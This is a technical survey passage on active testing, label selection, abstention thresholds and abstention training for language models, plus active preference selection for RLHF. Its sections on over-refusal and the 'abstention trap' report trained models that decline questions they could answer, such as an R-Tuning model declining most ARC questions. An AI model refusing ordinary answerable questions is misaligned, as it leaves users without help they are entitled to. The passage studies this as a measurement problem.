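They suggest two ways to meet the condition. One is to turn the scores into probabilities, so that a high score makes selection likely but not certain. The other is to pick a question at random with a small probability ε and the top-scoring question otherwise. With ε = 0.1, about ten of the 100 labels would be random. On the first draw, a question the model answers confidently would have a selection probability of only 0.0001 and a weight of 9.1, so a single error on such a question would add 9 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased but can vary widely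 depending on which questions are drawn.

### Why the bias can help in training

The same weights can be used in training, so that a model learns as if from a random sample. Farquhar and colleagues found that this weighting improved linear regression but gave slightly worse results for a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified images of handwritten digits.

One possible explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which makes the training loss too high. Correcting only for the selection of hard examples leaves the bias from overfitting in place. Linear regression overfits little, so it has less of that bias to offset.

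Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on a type of neural network that overfits less. If it were right, the bias-correcting weights should have helped, but they made no difference. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights remove bias but add variance, and the two effects offset each other. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) gives a third explanation, that uncertainty sampling implicitly minimises the number of mistakes, while ordinary training minimises a smoother substitute.

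It is still unsafe to ignore the confident group. *D-CALM* (2023) warns that a classifier trained by uncertainty sampling can become confidently wrong on examples it never selects for labelling. These experiments also used small models, and none trained a language model to abstain. Overfitting is no longer an issue when measuring a finished model, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights in that case.

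### Choosing questions with a surrogate model

*Active testing* selects questions to measure a finished model. The ideal probability of selecting a question is proportional to the model's loss on it, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE would then be exact after any number of labels. In the example, this means selecting only the 100 errors, each with a probability of 1/100. With the first label weighted 0.1, the estimate would already be 10%. Selecting questions this way requires knowing all the errors in advance.

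A *surrogate model* substitutes for this missing knowledge by predicting the probability of each possible answer. The procedure favours questions on which these predictions differ from those of the model under test. Earlier methods retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which takes a lot of computation for language models. Berrada and colleagues put a small number of randomly chosen labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated the surrogate afterwards. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for a model under test with 70 billion. The procedure could also select questions for labelling using the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the larger model only had to answer those questions.

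Berrada and colleagues found that active selection reduced squared estimation error by 32% compared with random selection, taking the median over datasets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. With random selection, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so 100 actively selected labels gave about the same error as 147 random ones.

They also tried to estimate the expected squared error of their loss estimate from a single run, by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for this squared error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% in most runs with at least 100 labels. We cannot infer from this how often an interval around an estimated error rate would contain the true rate.

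The evidence comes from Llama 2 and Gemma 3 4B, which are now old, and from tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as classifying the sentiment of a film review. The experiments estimated the average log loss, not the share of wrong answers. Log loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. On MMLU, the hardest of the five tasks, active testing still beat random selection in most cases, but not when the target was the 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt.

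The method does not transfer easily to written answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* combined LURE with token entropy and then with semantic entropy, and neither version beat random selection. The paper attributes this to the weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the target is unsure about, the question has a small chance of selection and a large weight, and a few such questions can dominate the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also attributes noisy estimates to extreme selection probabilities.

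Grouping questions, as in the 1,000-question example, was the alternative that worked. A small surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions with a semantic entropy of 0 form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. Each group receives labels in proportion to *N*(√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.75), where *N* is the group's size and *p* is the surrogate's average self-consistency. With GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4, 22 labels on GPQA Diamond were as informative as 30 random ones.

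The added 0.75 protects the estimate from self-consistent errors. Without it, a group in which the surrogate always agrees with itself would get almost no labels. If *p* were 0.6 in the example's uncertain group and 0.975 in its confident group, the rule would assign them about 25 and 75 labels respectively, nearly the reverse of the split that a search for errors would produce.

A surrogate can also predict the loss on unlabelled questions. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) average these predictions over the whole pool in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. They warn against using the target as its own surrogate, because the surrogate's errors should differ from the target's. If both models assign high probability to the false claim that Masahito Noto plays baseball, the predicted loss on that question is close to zero. LURE can still correct this mistake on average, because the question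 has some chance of being labelled, but an estimate based only on predictions cannot. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, using predictions to reduce the variance of LURE while keeping it unbiased. They tested the method on image classification and numerical predictions from tables.

### When the sample misses the confident errors

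An unbiased estimate can still come with a misleading margin of error. Suppose the tester in the example finds the expected 32 uncertain errors and no confident ones. The weighted estimate is 8%. Because all 20 labeled confident answers were correct, they appear to contribute no uncertainty, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 6.3% to 9.7%. The missing errors make the estimate too low and the interval too narrow, so the interval excludes the true rate of 10%.

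Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, report what looks like the same problem in data on card fraud. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the initial model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1%. Three methods used the model to help choose 2.5% of the transactions to label, and their 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 63 to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for random selection. Wu and colleagues suspect that the low coverage was mainly due to the rarity of fraud, and that guided selection made it worse by undersampling the model's confident mistakes.

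Fraud is much rarer than errors in most question pools. On seven other datasets, including two collections of language-model benchmarks, all the methods had coverage close to 95%. The proposed method was more precise than random selection on five of the seven, including both benchmark collections, and less precise on the other two. Continual retraining was one of its weaknesses and made the predictions worse on three datasets. A more elaborate selection method will therefore not necessarily beat a random sample.

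### Wrong labels among the apparent errors

The example so far assumes that every label is correct. Suppose instead that 1% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the pool. About 8 of the 780 correct confident answers will then look like errors, alongside the 20 real ones, so bad labels will account for more than a quarter of the apparent confident errors. Only about one of the 120 correct uncertain answers will look like an error, alongside 80 real ones. The better the model does on a group of questions, the larger the share of its apparent errors that comes from bad labels, so a search for confident errors also collects mislabelled questions.

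Berrada and colleagues encountered this when they used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as both surrogate and target on film reviews. Active testing did poorly, so they inspected the reviews to whose recorded labels the model assigned the lowest probability. The labels were wrong in 75% of the 45 most extreme cases and 67% of the 136 most extreme. Removing all 136 solved the problem.

The weights are a likely explanation. A strong model is confident about a plainly positive review, so the procedure rarely selects it. If such a review is selected and its recorded label is "negative", it has a large loss and a large weight. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well on the same task, perhaps because it was less confident and its selection probabilities were less extreme.

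Removing every such case would also remove some of the confident errors a researcher may be looking for. If 67% of the 136 labels were wrong, about 45 were correct, and those cases include real errors by the model. Checking the labels a second time would separate these errors from the labeling mistakes, and few questions need that check.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, propose a way to choose which labels to recheck. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 benchmark questions and flagged those on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the reference answer. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

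Those verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, it would produce the same pattern as a wrong label, and a panel of strong models might wrongly confirm that the label is wrong. A person with access to a reliable source should therefore make the second check.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

Sampling bias also distorts the choice of when a model should decline to answer. Suppose an operator accepts errors in up to 15% of answers. On ordinary questions with the same mix as the pool, the model's error rate is 10%, so it could answer everything. But the raw error rate on the 100 selected labels is 32.5%, so an operator who calibrates on them without weights will make the model decline all 200 uncertain questions, including 120 it would have answered correctly.

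A random audit sample corrects this bias. If the operator labels the answers to 200 random questions from ordinary traffic, about 20 will be wrong. The true error rate is then at most about 14%, with 95% confidence, so the model can answer everything. The same labels can test stricter thresholds, because the questions on each side of any cut-off appear in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) turns this into a general rule that computes an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold and picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target.

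Selected labels can also be used for calibration if the procedure recorded their selection probabilities. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) gives every item a minimum probability of being labelled and divides each observed loss by the item's actual probability. This preserves the risk guarantee, but as with LURE, a very small minimum leads to very large weights.

Even a random sample can go out of date. If uncertain questions rise from 20% to 50% of the traffic, the model's error rate rises from 10% to 21%, even if it gets no worse at answering either the uncertain questions or the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes et al., 2026) measured this effect on three small models. After the mix of questions changed, a threshold with a statistical guarantee exceeded its error budget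 in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds for each subject and level of difficulty eliminated these failures in 500 trials for two of the models on school science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found no complete solution either. Among its rules that still answered a useful share of questions under changed conditions, the best exceeded a 10% error limit in 2 or 3 of 27 tests. An operator therefore needs a fresh audit sample when the traffic changes, drawn from the new traffic rather than the original pool.

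### How many random labels an audit needs

The confident answers need a separate audit. If labeling *n* randomly chosen confident answers reveals no errors, the 95% upper limit on their error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound that Salem and colleagues use. For the 20 confident labels in the example, the limit is 14%, so finding no errors would still be compatible with more than 100 errors among the 800 answers.

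To bring the limit down to 2.5%, the tester needs 119 random labels with no errors (ln 0.05 / ln 0.975 = 118.3, rounded up). If one error turns up, the tester needs 188 labels, and if two turn up, 250. In a group of 800 answers, 110 error-free labels are enough, because the sample covers a noticeable part of the group. With a budget of 300 labels, an error-free audit of 119 would leave 181 for the search.

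A model will often fail the audit even if its error rate is below the limit. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that all 119 labels are clean is only 30%. If it is 2.5%, as in the example, the chance is 5%, the risk of a wrong conclusion that the tester accepted. A tester should therefore plan for more than 119 labels unless confident errors are very rare.

Setting separate limits for several subjects requires far more labels. Salem and colleagues divide the accepted risk among the groups so that all the limits hold at the same time. With five subjects, each limit has to hold with 99% confidence, which takes 182 clean labels per subject, or 910 in total.

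These label counts are enough to estimate an upper limit on the number of confident errors, but finding the errors takes many more labels. In the example, 119 random labels would uncover about three of the 20 confident errors. Uncovering half of them would take about 400 labels, or half the group.

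## Using the selected questions to train abstention

A tester can also use labelled questions to train the model, with "I don't know" as the target where its answer was wrong. Whether the model should decline a question depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −*c* and an abstention 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is better than abstaining only if

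*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5, and with *c* = 3, when it is above 0.75. With *c* = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model has no reason to abstain.

In the pool of 1,000 questions from the previous section, the model is right on 60% of the uncertain questions and 97.5% of the confident ones. With *c* = 3, answering an uncertain question scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, and answering a confident one scores 0.9. The model should therefore decline all 200 uncertain questions. With *c* = 1, it should answer them too, because doing so scores 0.2 on average.

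### Withholding answers or changing the model

An operator can apply this rule without any training by computing a score such as self-consistency for each new question and withholding the answer if the score is too low. The operator can easily move the cut-off if errors become more or less harmful, and can check it on a random audit sample. But computing the score may require sampling ten answers per question, and no cut-off on self-consistency will catch wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

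Training builds the decision to abstain into the model, which then needs to produce only one response. The model might also learn to decline some of its confident errors, since its hidden states weakly signal them. But the operator has to retrain the model to change *c*, and may lose correct answers that the model used to give. Neither approach has the zero-error guarantee of perfect selective classification.

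### Turning answers into training targets

The target for each training question is an answer if the model "knows" it and "I don't know" otherwise. R-Tuning, a 2024 method that newer studies use as a baseline, has versions that make this choice differently. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that marks a question as unknown if the model answers it incorrectly. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that relabels questions on which the model's sampled answers are inconsistent.

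The table shows both rules applied to three questions, each with ten sampled answers. The ice cream question comes from *KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Sampled answers | Label from a checked answer | Label from consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sport does Masahito Noto play? | "Baseball" ten times, all wrong | Unknown | Known |
| What is one component of the fire triangle? | Heat 4, fuel 3, oxygen 3, all right | Known | Unknown |
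| Where does Häagen-Dazs come from? | Poland 4, United States 2 (right), others 4 | Unknown, unless the checked answer happens to be right | Unknown |

With the Noto question, the consistency label marks a self-consistent error as knowledge. If the tester has no verified answer, the only available target is the model's own answer, so training teaches the model to keep answering "baseball". A dataset that supplies "football" avoids this, but then someone has had to label the question, and the example teaches the model a fact instead of teaching it to abstain.

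Checking a single answer has a weakness too, because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. An and colleagues also tested a stricter version of R-Tuning that samples ten answers and keeps a question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. This version labels the Noto question correctly and drops the ice cream question.

### Leaving out borderline questions

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, discards questions in what they call a gray zone. They first checked a model's answers to 10,000 trivia questions and trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of a question, whether the model would answer correctly. A flat boundary in the space of hidden states separates the probe's two predictions. They measured the distance to this boundary for about 77,600 further questions and kept the farthest quarter. The training target was the correct answer if the probe predicted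 the model would answer correctly, and "I don't know" otherwise.

Each trained model's score, out of 100, combines how well it answered questions that the original model had got right and how well it declined those that the original model had got wrong. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, training on the farthest quarter of questions scored 77.6, on a middle quarter 74.6 and on the nearest quarter 73.2. R-Tuning on randomly chosen questions with checked answers scored 75.0.

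The damage may come from bad labels rather than from borderline questions, so this result doesn't necessarily count against uncertainty sampling, which would choose the nearest quarter. The probe also supplied the labels, and its AUROC was below 0.6 among the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, so many of those labels were wrong. Random questions labelled by the probe scored 73.3, practically the same as the nearest quarter. An expert's verdicts would be more accurate, although borderline labels can still change on a retest.

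The stricter R-Tuning scored 76.2, lower than the main version of GeoDe but higher than a version that used the hidden state after the answer (75.6). Using repeated sampling to find and drop unstable questions may work about as well as using a probe, if the tester has the resources to check the samples.

Both approaches need a lot of data. When GeoDe kept only the farthest 6.25% of questions, or about 4,900, its score fell to 68.1, well below R-Tuning on random questions. Even that subset is much larger than a budget of 300 labels would allow.

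The proportion of "I don't know" targets also matters. An and colleagues varied it while keeping the training set at 20,000 questions, and found that a higher proportion led to fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. A search for errors produces an unusually high proportion of these targets. In the treaty example from the first section, 180 of the 300 selected questions (60%) would have "I don't know" as their target, though the model is wrong on only 10.5% of the pool.

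### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model samples several responses to each question, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to give responses that scored above the group's average. The obvious reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with *c* = 1. Gao and colleagues found that this reward can lead a model into what they call the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores above average. With the smallest batches they tried, the model soon declined every question, and learning stopped because all its responses earned the same reward.

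This training method rescales the rewards within each group, so a larger penalty *c* would not simply raise the threshold to *c*/(1 + *c*). If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 3 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that also contain a right answer.

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of answers sampled for a question. If at least one answer is right, right answers get +1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. To keep the model from learning to abstain too often, KARL uses a reward that only encourages right answers for half of the questions in an initial stage.

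This reward favours answering more than the threshold rule does. Suppose a group has eight responses, and seven of them are answers that each have a chance *p* of being right. Abstaining in the eighth earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, so it has a higher expected reward than answering if (1 − *p*)⁷ > *p*, which holds when *p* is below about 0.2. The cut-off rises as more of the seven are abstentions, and reaches 0.5 when only one is an answer.

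Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and tested it on other questions from the same set. The last two columns of the table show scores per 100 questions, calculated from their results with the scoring rule from the start of this section.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
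| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| R-Tuning, consistency labels | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL reduced wrong answers by more than two-thirds while slightly increasing right ones, and it has the best score at *c* = 1. But the fixed reward scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. At *c* = 3, a model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than KARL's score and almost as high as the best in the table. A method that improves the balance between answering and abstaining may therefore still be unsuitable where errors are heavily penalized.

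The table also shows how training can make labels out of date. Rewarding right answers raised accuracy on unseen questions from 38.7% to 56.3%, so at least 17.6% of all the unseen questions went from wrong or declined to right. Training on labels made beforehand would have taught the model to decline questions that it could learn to answer. KARL avoids this by judging each question afresh from the model's current samples, but it needs a verified answer for all 19,200 questions.

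Self-consistent errors are a problem even with verified answers. If every response in a group gives the same wrong answer, they all earn −1, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the group. Training on that question can teach the model to decline it only if at least one response abstains. If the model abstains 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will include an abstention. The model might still learn to decline the question from training on similar ones.

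### Over-refusal and new subjects

A model trained to abstain can decline questions that it used to answer correctly, which researchers call over-refusal. The clearest case in Gao and colleagues' tests was the R-Tuning model, which was trained on search queries and tested on ARC-Challenge, the multiple-choice school science test. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 81.7% of these questions correctly. After R-Tuning, it declined 87.8% of them and answered 10.3% correctly. The change of format may have contributed as much as the change of subject. KARL transferred far better, with 80.0% answered correctly and 9.1% declined.

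An and colleagues' results also suggest that improvements carry over only partly to other datasets. For Qwen3-8B, GeoDe's advantage over R-Tuning was 2.6 points on TriviaQA, which both methods used for training, and 2.9 on Natural Questions, but only 0.5 on science exam questions and 0.7 on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA.

A penalty for needless abstention can limit over-refusal. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognise questions that lack necessary information, such as one that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. On questions without an answer, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know", or 1 if it also correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

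After training, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, while its refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the penalty, it declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. Much of the improvement did not require training, since adding five worked examples to the original model's prompt, including one with an unanswerable question, raised its refusals to 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones.

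However, Abstain-R1's reward is unsuitable for teaching a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores higher than an abstention, so guessing earns more reward even when the guess has almost no chance of being right. The model can learn to detect incomplete questions, but its reward does not encourage it to decline an answerable question such as "What sport does Masahito Noto play?" when it lacks the answer.

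Training a model to reason can also make it less likely to abstain. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, cite this as a finding of AbstentionBench, a benchmark that covers many kinds of unanswerable question. Similarly, Liang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 declined 31.2% of the unanswerable questions in the Abstain-QA test, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, declined 9.1%. R1 also declined fewer answerable questions (0.2% against 4.3%), so it seems more likely to answer in general.

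Jung and Gonen tested 23 models on invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry". When asked whether a term existed, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B wrongly answered yes at most 4% of the time. When asked what the term meant, it made up a definition in 41% of cases at its medium reasoning setting and 55% at its low one. Longer reasoning therefore does not seem to cause the made-up definitions.

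Some apparent skill at abstaining is just a general tendency to refuse. The models that most often declined to describe invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones. Abstaining responses can also be inaccurate. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found false information in 17%, usually about a related concept that the model offered as help.

### Training only on what the model can recall

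Ordinary fine-tuning can encourage a model to guess, because the model learns to imitate answers containing facts it does not know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Recall Rewrite, a method that removes such facts from the training data. It splits each reference answer into separate claims and has a stronger model write five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the reference answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

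This test also uses consistency, but it compares the samples with a reference answer as well as with one another. If Noto plays football in the reference answer and the model always outputs baseball, the claim counts as unknown.

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 conversations prepared in this way, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252. FActScore, another common measure, rose from 34.1 to 76.4, partly because refusals count as perfect answers. Without them, the new score would be about 52.

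To check the cause, a further experiment varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the numbers of answers and refusals the same. When all the factual claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and it declined 214 of the 500 requests. When half were unknown, support fell to 39.5% and refusals to 13. Replacing the remaining known claims with unknown ones lowered support only slightly further, to 39.1%. The experiment covers a single small model, but it suggests that even a moderate share of unfamiliar facts in the training data can undo much of the benefit.

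### Teaching the missing answers

A tester can teach a model the answer to a question instead of teaching it to decline. This takes more labelling work, because the tester must supply the right answer, while training abstention only requires marking the model's answer as wrong. The benefit is also narrower. Learning which sport Noto plays does not teach the model about another footballer, whereas abstention could in principle spread to similar unlabelled questions.

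KA2L, the method of Yin and colleagues, selects questions for this purpose in three steps:

1. It computes semantic entropy for an initial set of questions and trains a probe to predict whether a question's entropy is high ("unknown") or low ("known").
2. The probe sorts a larger pool without further sampling. A second network can turn the hidden states of unknown questions into new questions on related subjects.
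3. Annotators supply the answers to the unknown questions, and the model trains on them.

The table shows ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-L measures how closely a response matches the wording of the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. MedMCQA is a set of medical exam questions.

| Training questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, half known and half unknown | 45.2 | 49.8 | 30.1 |
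| 5,000 unknown | 45.0 | 49.2 | 30.0 |
| 5,000 random ones from the 10,000 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 26.7 |
| 5,000 with the highest next-token entropy | 37.9 | 46.3 | 26.7 |
| 5,000 known | 32.6 | 43.2 | 23.4 |

Training on the 5,000 unknown questions worked almost as well as training on all 10,000, which is the basis for the claim that KA2L halves the cost of annotation. But the saving depends on how Yin and colleagues built the set: half of its questions were known and could be left out because they added little. In a pool where 90% of the questions are unknown, leaving out the known ones would save only 10%.

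The comparison with uncertainty sampling is also weaker than it looks. That baseline used the entropy of only the first token after the prompt, while KA2L's labels were based on the meanings of whole answers. The result is therefore better evidence about which measure of uncertainty to use than about whether uncertainty is a good guide.

ROUGE-L cannot show how many facts the model learned. Before training, the model scored 3.5 on Natural Questions, yet Gao and colleagues found that it answered 38.7% of such questions correctly. Much of the rise must therefore come from learning to give short answers in the expected form. The generated questions helped this model little. Adding 5,000 of them to the 5,000 unknown questions raised the score by 0.6 on MedMCQA and lowered it by 0.6 on Natural Questions, though each new question needed a verified answer.

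In KA2L, a question is "unknown" if the model answers it inconsistently, whether or not the answers are wrong. The probe would probably class the Noto question as known, so no annotator would see it and the error would remain. Some of the unknown questions in Yin and colleagues' examples are unclear, such as one that asks for the president of the supreme court without naming a country. Others have several acceptable answers or answers that change from year to year.

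A more general worry is that training on unfamiliar facts made Becker and colleagues' model less reliable on other subjects. KA2L was not tested for this, or for whether the model still abstains when it should. Becker and colleagues think that retrieval, which lets the model look facts up, and further training on large amounts of text are better ways to add knowledge.

### Uncertain or random questions?

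A tester with a fixed budget would want to know whether uncertain questions teach abstention better than the same number of random ones. An and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they used the probe to label their borderline questions and do not state how many random questions R-Tuning used. KA2L compares equal numbers of questions, but it teaches the model answers rather than abstention.

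There is some evidence that it can matter which examples are selected. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated how strongly each example in a fine-tuning set affected a model's tendency to abstain, then replaced the responses of the most influential 2.5% with abstentions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this generally increased abstention on unanswerable questions more than rewriting the same number of random examples. But the estimate measures an example's effect on training, not the model's uncertainty about the answer, and a larger increase in abstention is useful only if over-refusal does not also rise.

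A direct test would compare selection rules using the same number of trusted labels for each. A researcher could select sets of 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 questions from one large pool at random, by semantic entropy, and by a mixed rule that reserves some labels for confident answers, then check the model's answers against a reliable source. Every version would use the same training method and the same proportion of "I don't know" targets, because changing that proportion is enough to change how often a model abstains.

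The researcher would then test each model on random questions from the pool and on a subject absent from training, using the score from the start of this section with several values of *c*. They would also need to count the right answers lost through training and the self-consistent errors that remained. To check whether training was worthwhile, they could use the same labels to set an abstention threshold for the original model, applied when it answers.

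Selecting questions by entropy would probably do worst on the self-consistent errors, because the training set would contain only questions the model is uncertain about and therefore no examples of confident errors.

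## Using uncertainty to choose what overseers label

Many requests, such as "Explain this contract to me", have no answer key. Developers instead ask an overseer, either a person or another AI model, which of two answers is better. A *reward model* learns from these verdicts to score answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each verdict is one label, and the labelling budget limits how many the overseer can give.

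Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that the overseer prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(1 beats 2) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

### An ensemble as the acquisition function

As in query-by-committee, disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can show which comparisons the models have not yet learned to judge. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper popularised RLHF, asked people to judge the comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed most. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), Cercola, Capretti and Formentin describe this as a crude approximation to choosing the most informative comparisons, and report that Christiano and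 colleagues found the method lowered performance in some tasks.

Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. In a small test with a 70-million-parameter model, another AI model acted as overseer and judged 1,400 comparisons. Each comparison paired the answer that looked best with the alternative whose chance of beating it was most uncertain. The reward model predicted 59.6% of unseen verdicts correctly, compared with 56.1% after training on random pairs. Guessing would get 50%, so neither version had learned much.

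### Rules for ranking comparisons

Newer methods turn the ensemble's disagreement into confidence bounds. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, take an answer's average score across the ensemble and add or subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. The bounds for two answers give a range for the difference between them, as in these three invented comparisons:

| Comparison | Estimated difference | Range of the difference | Range of the probability |
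|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 45 to 60% |
| B | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 | 33 to 91% |
| C | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 73 to 99% |

Entropy selects A, whose estimate is closest to 50%. A rule based on the widest range of scores selects C. InfoMax selects B, which has the widest range of probabilities. DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues propose, selects C because it has the highest upper bound and so might involve the largest gap in quality.

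In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that C needs no label if the aim is only to find the better answer. Its range is wide but lies entirely above zero, so the better answer is already clear. They rank comparisons by how far the range would have to shrink to exclude zero, which is half its width minus the size of the estimated difference. This gives 0.7 for B, 0.2 for A and −1 for C.

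The rule can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a true difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zhao and Jun prove that getting every winner right takes about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels if the widest range is always labelled next, but about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 with their rule. However, about half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie, where a mistake does little harm and the overseer picks the better answer only 52.5% of the time.

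*Fisher information* measures how precisely a set of labels would determine the reward model's weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer, where a list of features describes each answer. If *x* is the difference between the two lists and *p* the predicted probability, the information in a batch is

*I* = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) *x* *x*ᵀ

Their rule selects the batch for which this matrix has the largest determinant. With one feature of weight 1, a comparison contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*x*², where *x* is the difference between the two answers in that feature. This is 0 for identical answers, 0.20 for a difference of 1, 0.44 for 2.4 and 0.17 for 5. The most informative comparison is therefore one in which the model gives the better answer about a 92% chance of winning, whereas selecting by entropy would choose identical answers. With several features, the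 rule also favors varied batches. For example, the determinant is 0 for two comparisons whose answers differ only in the same feature, because they provide no information about the other features.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on two datasets. Three language models generated the answers, and existing reward models served as overseers. The Fisher rules gave the best and most stable results, ahead of entropy and a rule that picks the largest predicted differences. The Fisher rules worked better with small batches of labels and frequent retraining.

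### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues tested nine rules on about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote answers, and most of the rules picked two of the answers for a large language model to judge. The researchers then used the comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting points, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

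| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best against worst after judging all | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

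InfoMax, the purest form of uncertainty sampling in the test, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Its lead for the reward model was within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. The rules that look for a large gap in quality produced better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction was smaller for the reward model, which took about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set without active selection.

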